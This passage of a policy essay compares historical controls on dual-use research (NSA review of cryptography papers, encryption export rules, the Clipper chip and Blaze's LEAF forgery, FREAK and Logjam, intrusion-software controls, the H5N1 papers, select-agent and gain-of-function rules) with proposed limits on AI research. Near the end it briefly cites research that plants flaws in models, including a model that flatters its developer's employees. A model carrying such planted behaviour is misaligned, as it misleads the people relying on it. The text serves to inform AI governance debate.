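The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It proposed that authors send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from five people, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. The author could ignore both the NSA's request and the second opinion. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system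 would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through this review. The NSA had concerns about two of them and resolved both cases with the authors. Pierce nevertheless calls the system a failure and repeats a claim that researchers had almost entirely ignored it. That claim is hard to reconcile with Wallerstein's figures, because the field published fewer than 100 papers a year. But MIT routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography papers, so a few willing institutions may have supplied most of the 46.

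The NSA worried that a major breakthrough could spread among journal reviewers before the agency had seen it. The prepublication review system lasted about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

### Grants and conferences

The NSA also tried to influence who received research money. In 1975 it claimed that only it could fund cryptography research. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, found no basis for this claim, but from 1977 the NSF sent the NSA relevant proposals for comment.

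In the summer of 1980, Inman told the NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The NSA offered to fund the work instead. Adleman feared that his results would end up classified and insisted on an NSF grant. He got it in December, with a new condition that he hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, which did not arrive until September 1981. Pierce mentions another scientist who turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control.

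The NSA had already missed the most important proposal when it approved an earlier NSF application from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's own history, the proposal was too general for its reviewers to spot the threat. They were probably the best-qualified reviewers in the world, but they could not foresee the result, just as a reviewer in 2017 could not have foreseen what reinforcement learning from human feedback would do for chatbots.

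Official threats worked better at conferences than Meyer's personal letter had. In August 1982 the State, Commerce and Defense Departments threatened to enforce ITAR against an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. The organisers withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers, which was more than the NSA had seen by that year in its voluntary review of cryptography. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that presenting technical data at an open meeting may count as exporting it, because foreigners can attend.

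### Weak encryption for export

The US government tried to gain the kind of legal control over cryptography that it had over atomic secrets, an attempt Diffie and Landau (2002) call a dramatic failure. It had more success controlling products. Encryption counted as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export anything that contained it, or even to offer free encryption software online. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the licence requirement discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all.

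Companies could easily export only weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. A 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as much work.

Some people got around the export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code on paper and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

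Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, went to court after the State Department told him that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case that Mark and Scher rely on for AI code therefore left no binding appeals ruling.

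Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code without a licence, but would need one for four of his five programs in electronic form. Junger sued, and in 2000 the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to a lower court because the rules had changed. The lawsuit concerned only Junger's work, and nobody has counted the researchers who withheld their code instead of suing.

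The export rules changed in two main steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the military export list to the Commerce Department's, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. From January 2000, companies could sell mass-market products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post public source code after notifying the government. American software companies' worry about losing foreign customers probably did as much to bring about these changes as the lawsuits did.

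### The Clipper chip and its reviewers

In April 1993 the government offered to let companies export strong encryption freely if they used the Clipper chip, which allowed the government to recover the key to any conversation. The chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. To reassure the public, the government invited 11 outside experts to study Skipjack and report on it. Participants had to obtain security clearances and could not reveal how the cipher worked, and six of the 11 declined.

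The other five met for three days in June and three in July, worked separately in between, and published their findings on 28 July. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes NSA staff as forthcoming. Skipjack's designer explained the reason for every feature, and NSA staff helped the reviewers run statistical tests on the agency's supercomputer. The reviewers also checked Skipjack against differential cryptanalysis, which looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. A full evaluation would have taken years, so they concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own.

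Part of their reasoning did not depend on secret information. DES, the civilian standard at the time, had 56-bit keys, so Skipjack had 2²⁴ times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as much as trying every DES key did in 1993. The five reviewers also concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut. They left other parts of the system for a later report because the government was still designing them.

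Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in one of those other parts. Before two Clipper chips could communicate, they had to exchange a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The LEAF contained the 80-bit key for the conversation, encrypted so that the government could recover it, as well as the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. A chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid LEAF. But the receiving chip did not know the sending chip's secret key, so it could test only the checksum.

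A random block passes a 16-bit checksum about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze used a card containing a similar chip to test random blocks until one passed. Anyone who did this could use the strong cipher while sending the government a LEAF that was useless for a wiretap.

*NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994) reproduces the reply from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had organised the review. NIST pointed out that the method exposed nobody's messages, that it was too slow for phone calls (Blaze himself gave a delay of 28 minutes), and that criminals had easier ways to avoid a wiretap. NIST also wrote that the chip's designers had known about the weakness from the start and had accepted it because only 16 of the 128 bits were left for the checksum.

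If so, the five reviewers could have caught the flaw. NSA staff had briefed them on the LEAF, and they only had to ask how hard it would be to forge one. Blaze had far less information, because he never saw Skipjack's design or the classified details of the LEAF. But he could experiment freely on a device, and the NSA had agreed to let him publish his results. Managers at Bell Laboratories also defended his right to publish, although AT&T was the only company selling a full product based on the chip.

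The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. After several hours of analysis, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported an attack on a version with 16 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. They soon extended the attack to 31 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) reports that the longer attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, a quarter of the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key, and does not work on the full cipher. But when they removed three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which combine pieces of data, an ordinary computer could break the altered cipher in seconds.

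The reviewers' verdict on Skipjack therefore held up, but the public had not known how small the cipher's security margin was. The five reviewers could not have found the 31-round attack with the methods of 1993, because Biham and colleagues developed a new method for it. Open analysis also exposed the analysts' own mistakes. In 2001 the cryptographer Louis Granboulan found a problem in several attacks that a second group had published.

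Evaluators working inside AI companies are in much the same position as the five reviewers in Brickell's group, with deep access, limited time and restrictions on what they can reveal. They can reach a correct conclusion, as Brickell's group did, but Blaze's discovery is a reason to let other researchers test the companies' products too, even if those researchers know much less about how the products work.

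### The flaws found in 2015

Weak export encryption was still causing problems 15 years after the government relaxed the rules. In the 1990s, engineers added weak modes to SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, to comply with US export law. These modes limited RSA keys to 512 bits. (RSA keys have to be much longer than Skipjack's because an attacker can break them by factoring, which is faster than trying every possible key.) After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak modes, but many servers still accepted them.

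In March 2015, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French research institute INRIA and colleagues announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website changes the browser's request to ask for export-grade RSA. The website then sends a 512-bit key, which the browser should reject. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, explains that Apple's software and the widely used OpenSSL library accepted it because of a bug. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

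Two months later, a team with some of the same members announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method. In that method, two computers agree openly on a prime number p and another number g. One chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other chooses a secret number b and sends the remainder for gᵇ. Each can then calculate the remainder for gᵃᵇ, which becomes their shared key. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both calculate 2 as the key.

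An eavesdropper has to recover a or b to get the key, which is very hard if p is large enough. But most of the work depends only on p. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that two 512-bit primes accounted for 92% of the popular sites that still allowed export-grade Diffie-Hellman. They spent a week preparing for each prime and could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. Logjam worked even when the browser had no faults, because the protocol gave browsers no reliable way to tell that a server had chosen the weak mode.

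Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to count the servers vulnerable to FREAK, and Adrian and colleagues did the same for Logjam.

| Servers using HTTPS (encrypted web connections) | At risk from FREAK, 3 March 2015 | At risk from FREAK after the first fixes | At risk from Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
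| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not given |

These figures are shares of servers that attackers could have exploited, and nobody knows how many they did exploit. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) blames the export rules for weakening protocols so much that people using modern encryption were harmed. Programmers and website owners share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the weak modes. But without the rules, engineers would have had little reason to create those modes.

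### Controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export control lists and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered tools for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with such software, and technical information for developing it.

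Much of what defenders use fits this description. Security researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a short program that gets past a computer's protections and runs the researcher's own instructions. Companies also buy tools that generate and deliver exploits so they can test their own networks. Because published information was exempt, a researcher could post an exploit online for everyone, including criminals, but might need a licence to send it privately to the foreign company that could fix the flaw.

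In May 2015 BIS proposed a US version, which would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for tools that included zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Under the deemed-export rule, a researcher could have needed a licence to discuss an exploit with a foreign colleague in the same office.

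BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Most critics were predicting harm rather than reporting it. Google, for example, wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover emails, bug reports and some conversations among its own staff. A few people did report actual harm in countries that had already adopted the controls. HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications, and a student at Northumbria University in England left exploits out of his published dissertation, partly because of the controls.

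BIS dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the United States decided to renegotiate the controls. Security researchers joined its delegation. In December 2017 the members removed the penalty for reporting a flaw privately by exempting technical information shared to report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it. They also exempted technical information shared to respond to a cyberattack.

The exemptions were narrower than some researchers wanted. They did not cover commercial testing tools, and they did not clearly cover a researcher who shared an unpublished exploit with another researcher who had no role in fixing the flaw. External AI researchers often share work in this way, discussing unfinished results with each other as well as with developers. The United States adopted its own version of the controls in 2021, with a broad licence exception for cybersecurity work. Correcting the international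 wording had taken four years, and turning it into a US rule took another four.

### Whether controls bought time

The best argument for the cryptography controls is that even a temporary delay was valuable. Codes stay in use for decades. In 1982 the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, and some of the equipment still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War. The agency feared that publications would shorten the life of these systems and prompt foreign governments to replace codes the NSA could read. Strong encryption became common in ordinary products only after 2000, more than 20 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, partly because of the export rules.

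Inman himself gives a different main reason. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the harm to intelligence was smaller than he had feared because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption at first. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the controls and how much from this lack of demand, because the NSA keeps secret what it could read.

Relaxing the rules did not immediately make police wiretaps useless either. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never stopped them from getting evidence. Investigators could usually find the same messages unencrypted on someone's computer. However, these figures date from before encrypted messaging apps became widespread, and they don't cover foreign intelligence.

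The delay also harmed security. Blaze writes that the dispute preoccupied cryptographers just as engineers were laying the foundations of the web, which has suffered from poor security ever since. In 1977, Hellman had warned Stanford's lawyer that weak commercial cryptography was a threat to national security. Inman now largely agrees, and cites the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. Hellman regrets how he decided to publish, because he feels that he followed his ego instead of asking whether it was right.

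### How AI differs from cryptography

A graduate student could make a major advance in cryptography with very little equipment. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive chips, which governments can count and license, so controls on training should work better than controls on ciphers did. But controls on finished models and papers may work no better, because these are as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP was. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than those on physical goods.

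External AI researchers also have less freedom to resist than the cryptographers did. Hellman could ignore Meyer's letter because he needed nothing from the NSA. Researchers who lose access to a closed model, as users did in June, can still publish old findings or sue, but they cannot continue their experiments in the meantime. Researchers who use open weights are closer to the cryptographers' position.

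A single model release could also do more harm than a published cipher. A cipher protects the people who use it, and the loss to intelligence agencies grows gradually as more people adopt it. If someone released a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons, attackers could start using it the same day. Website owners could fix FREAK by changing their servers' settings, but nobody can recall published weights. These differences are a good reason to control the weights of the most dangerous models more strictly than the United States controlled encryption, but not to restrict papers on probes or sparse autoencoders.

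Prepublication review would also be harder to run for AI. Wallerstein attributed the results in cryptography to unusual conditions: only a few dozen researchers, very few worrying papers, and an agency that understood the subject because it used cryptography every day. By contrast, people at hundreds of institutions want to do alignment research. A 60-day review was a minor delay for an agency whose codes lasted decades, but would be a long one in AI, where the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

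## What restrictions on dual-use biology did

Biology is a closer comparison than cryptography for the fear that one piece of AI research could do sudden and irreversible harm, because an altered virus might start an epidemic, which a published cipher cannot do. Much research on dangerous germs is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used to protect people or to harm them. For example, health officials can use the results of an experiment to learn which mutations to watch for, but an attacker can use the same results to learn which ones to make.

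### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). It did not spread from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried to find out, both with US government funding. Each altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for humans. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

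US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review both papers. The panel had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the panel found the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The panel was less worried, at least at first, about accidents in laboratories that repeated the work.

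*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the panel wanted people with a legitimate need to know to still have access to the methods. The journals would print the shortened papers in March 2012, and authorised researchers would receive the rest, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

Fouchier wanted full publication, above all for the scientists who monitor flu in countries where H5N1 was circulating. He argued that if they found his mutations in the field, those countries would have to stamp out the outbreak aggressively. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* also records his view that terrorists had much easier options than engineering a flu virus.

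The plan for authorised readers failed because nobody would run it. Someone had to decide which scientists qualified, send them the details and keep the details from spreading further. Ken Berns, a member of the panel, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism existed for this and that no agency was willing to take it on. The job was unattractive because, by Fouchier's argument about monitoring, laboratories in many countries would have had a good claim to the methods, and each new reader would have made a leak more likely.

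In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the panel to review revised papers, which included more detail on how well the viruses spread. In March the panel reversed itself, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Most members now thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, but Berns says the failure of the redaction plan also influenced the decision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

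The dispute therefore delayed the papers by several months, but the published versions included everything the panel had originally wanted to withhold. People who propose to share dangerous AI findings only with approved researchers, as Nate Soares did for interpretability, would need to find someone willing to administer that access, which the panel could not do.

### A Dutch export licence for a paper

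Fouchier also faced export controls from his own government. The American debate had surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as their only means of control, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

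Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, then applied under protest. The Dutch government granted the licence in April. Publishing without one could have brought six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

Erasmus then sued over the principle. In September 2013, judges in Haarlem sided with the government, ruling that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons (DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013)). Similar Dutch studies would have needed permits too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In the summer of 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without settling the principle.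 It held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had asked for a permit and received it.

The licence requirement delayed Fouchier by only a few weeks, but after three years of litigation Dutch virologists still did not know whether they could publish such work without permission. The EU's exemption for information in the public domain may be of little help to an author, because a paper is not in the public domain until someone publishes it. An alignment team in Rotterdam would face the same problem if the EU put the team's methods on a control list.

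### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The bird flu dispute was about information. US law had already restricted the germs themselves, and these controls are old enough for researchers to try to measure their effects.

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces these restrictions to 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law stopped him from owning them, and prosecutors could convict him only of wire fraud. Congress responded with rules on shipping dangerous germs and toxins, which the government calls select agents. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that year, made it a crime to possess such agents without a peaceful purpose and barred some people from handling them, including most citizens of countries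 that the US government accuses of supporting terrorism. A 2002 law required laboratories to register and accept inspections, and their staff to pass security checks.

In 2010, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of these two laws in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, leaving out reviews and other papers that the rules would not affect, and divided these counts by federal research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not regulate. Morse gives their results, and the last column here is calculated from them.

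| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* summarises this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But a *Klebsiella* paper also became 1.5 times as expensive, which the laws cannot explain. Dividing the anthrax and Ebola figures by 1.5 to adjust for this makes an anthrax paper about 3.7 times as expensive as before and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times.

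Even these lower figures probably include more than the effect of the laws. Both organisms came under the same rules, yet the rise for anthrax was more than twice as large. One possible reason is that funding rose after the 2001 anthrax attacks, and money for a new laboratory or a vaccine trial may produce few papers for years. Another is that laboratories working on Ebola already had very strict precautions, so the new rules may have changed less for them. Morse adds that Dias's team did not account for the kind of research or for the cost of animals and high-security laboratories, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The study is decent evidence that controlled research became less efficient, but it only weakly indicates how much of the loss the laws caused.

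It also found things that critics of the laws had not predicted. The total number of papers on both organisms rose. More institutions took part, military laboratories worked more with others, and new scientists entered the field, though many soon left it. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. Most researchers whom Dias's team telephoned said that collaboration had grown since 2002 but had become slower and more tedious, especially when it involved sending samples to foreign partners. Nearly all complained about paperwork.

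Other surveys also suggest that the field adapted with some difficulty. In 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select agent research. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

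The security benefit is also hard to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts, and investigators confirmed one lost sample among 3,412 shipments. Nobody has comparable figures for the years before the rules, so thefts may have been just as rare then. People with some training can still isolate many of the listed germs from nature. The anthrax spores in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, where an attacker would have had legitimate access. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that drafted the original framework, says both the harms and the benefits are hard to establish.

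### From a funding pause to a ban

Accidents in 2014 led to the next round of controls. Leading US government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of the accidents involved an engineered virus, but they made it harder to trust that laboratories could contain one.

On 17 October 2014 the White House suspended federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Officials called this gain-of-function research, though biologists use that term for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The heads of funding agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

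The pause was supposed to last until the government had weighed the risks and adopted a new policy. This took two international symposia, a contractor's risk-benefit analysis, a report from the NSABB and guidance from the White House. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lifted its pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began. HHS includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The pause continued for agencies that never wrote their own review policy.

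US policy then changed twice more.

| Policy | Research it covers | Treatment of disease surveillance and vaccine work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Experiments expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Blocked if it involved such experiments, unless an agency head found it urgently necessary |
| 2017 framework | Work with enhanced pathogens that are likely both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | Exempt from review |
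| 2024 policy | Similar work, but including pathogens that cause only moderate disease | Reviewed if it creates or uses such a pathogen |
| 2026 policy | Work on any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | No exemption for surveillance, though development of essential medical products may continue |

These policies depend on a reviewer forecasting, before an experiment, whether it is likely to produce a dangerous pathogen. Some researchers objected that if they knew the result in advance, they would not need to do the experiment. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether anyone should have started it. He is right, but his reply does not make the forecasts more accurate.

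In seven years, HHS reviewed only four proposals under the 2017 framework. It approved two after changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Epstein writes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research escaped review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

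The vague terms also confused the public debate. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Both could be right by their own definitions. Epstein points out that Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that required review under the 2017 framework.

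The 2024 policy dropped the exemption for surveillance and vaccine work, on the grounds that a good purpose does not make a dangerous virus safer. Ordinary sampling and sequencing would rarely need review, since they do not enhance pathogens, but researchers had to watch for unexpected results. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy vastly expanded the list of agents and experiments that needed review. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the same week President Trump signed an order to replace it.

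### The policy of July 2026

Under Trump's order, NIH stopped paying for existing projects before it had new rules on which were too dangerous. A June 2025 notice, quoted in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*, ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign groups in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight. It suspended such projects elsewhere until there was a new policy. The order's deadlines had passed by September without a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research were also disappointed and suspected that NIH was still funding risky virology.

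The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that is meant to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include helping a germ spread, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, making it resistant to treatment, changing which hosts it infects and bringing back an extinct pathogen. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

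If research *could* have one of these outcomes, a single government-wide body has to review it before an agency may fund it. The scientist and a committee at their university first prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan to prevent the prohibited outcome. The review body should then answer within 90 days where feasible, or within 30 in urgent cases. A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, both the scientist and the university can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years.

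These penalties matter because the line between banned and allowed research is unclear. The policy bans research that might make a germ resistant to treatment, but under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the value of research that contributes to new medicines. Scientists often need to study resistance to develop a better drug. Someone adapting a virus to grow well for vaccine production might wonder whether this changes the hosts it can infect. A cautious scientist could drop the experiment rather than risk five years of funding, and no official would record a refusal.

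The suspensions so far suggest such worries are reasonable. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 are still suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Officials also stopped some antibody research that did not directly involve a pathogen. Neither kind of research resembles the flu experiments that started the debate.

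Scientists who study infectious disease have objected strongly. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's members have funding at stake, but Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, also has doubts. He said the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

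The policy's effect depends largely on how agencies apply it. It gave them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance, and universities until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says work NIH has paused will stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Some projects have been on hold since mid-2025 while officials decide whether they are dangerous.

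### The case for the controls

Defenders of restrictions usually argue that some dangerous research has little protective value compared with its risk. Epstein gives the clearest version of this argument. From 2013 to 2024, US policy required that an enhanced pathogen be one that could plausibly cause a pandemic anyway, a requirement Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle.

Suppose a scientist wants to build a virus that would almost certainly never arise in nature. A vaccine against it would protect people only if the virus escaped from the laboratory or someone released it, so the research would defend against a danger it had created. General knowledge from the experiment might help against another disease, but Epstein thinks such a vague benefit cannot justify risking a pandemic, because the same reasoning would justify any experiment. He says the principle's removal from the 2024 policy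 is difficult to explain.

This test is useful because it applies to individual experiments rather than a whole field. The bird flu experiments pass it, since H5N1 was already circulating and could have evolved to spread between people. Much AI safety research would pass a similar test. Sheshadri and colleagues chose to plant flaws that developers might plausibly introduce into models by accident, and a model that flatters Anthropic employees is far less dangerous than a pandemic virus.

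Voluntary restraint has also worked at times. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They had planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year while governments worked on rules. The pause depended on a small group who knew one another and whose funders were watching. Restraint is harder when rivals work in secret. In 1974, American biologists called for a halt to some genetic engineering until they had agreed on precautions, while the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme.

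The warning about mirror life came even earlier in a technology's development. Many molecules in living things can have a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants that could not fight it off. In December 2024, before anyone had made a mirror organism, 38 scientists publicly warned against creating one, including some who had been working towards it.

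Existing policy would not have covered this danger. Epstein notes that the 2024 rules applied to changes to existing pathogens but not to dangerous organisms designed from scratch. The 2026 policy closed part of the gap by barring federal agencies from funding research on mirror organisms. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror organisms by law, and scientists still disagreed about whether a ban would be premature.

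Mirror life was an unusually easy case for restraint because no company sold it, no country depended on it, and few scientists had built a career on it. AI companies that stopped improving their models would give up much more. The example is more relevant to narrow lines of AI research that nobody has started yet.

### Limiting data instead of research

The 2026 policy mostly does not restrict computer work. A scientist may use federal money to develop a biological AI model, or even to design a new organism on a computer, unless the project involves a country or institution of concern. The restrictions apply if a proposal includes plans to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

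Some biosecurity researchers now look at the data such models learn from. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the governance of biological data as a separate part of prevention, alongside controls on general AI models, specialised biological AI tools, and laboratories and companies that make DNA.

A data rule is attractive because it can be very narrow. To predict which changes make a virus more transmissible, an AI model learns mainly from measurements that link particular mutations to transmissibility, and few laboratories can produce these. Under tiered access, ordinary genetic sequences would stay in open databases. Scientists who wanted more sensitive data would have to identify themselves and explain their purpose, and they could analyse the most dangerous data only on a secure computer, without downloading them.

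Developers can also voluntarily leave data out of training. When the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, trained its open DNA model Evo 2, it excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Anyone can still download the model, and researchers can study its internal workings. But the omission makes Evo 2 less useful to scientists predicting how a human virus will evolve. It also does not stop someone from training the model further on viral sequences that are already public, so tiered access would work better for new data than for data already released.

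It would also need someone to choose the approved readers, the step at which the bird flu plan failed. Choosing them should be easier for a database than for two journal papers, because a database already has a permanent operator who can keep records and withdraw access. NIH similarly vets researchers who want patients' genetic data.

Such a rule would not affect most alignment and interpretability researchers, who don't need measurements of viral transmissibility. The main exceptions are the small teams that test whether models can help design a pathogen. They might need restricted data to judge whether a model's answer is correct, and they already have to consider export law.

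### Germs, code and weights

The controls on select agents work as well as they do because the agents are physical. By the end of 2012, the US government had registered more than 400 facilities and approved over 13,000 people for access to them. Inspectors can visit those laboratories, check their freezers and track each shipment, and someone may notice a missing vial. When someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place, and the copy can spread widely the same day.

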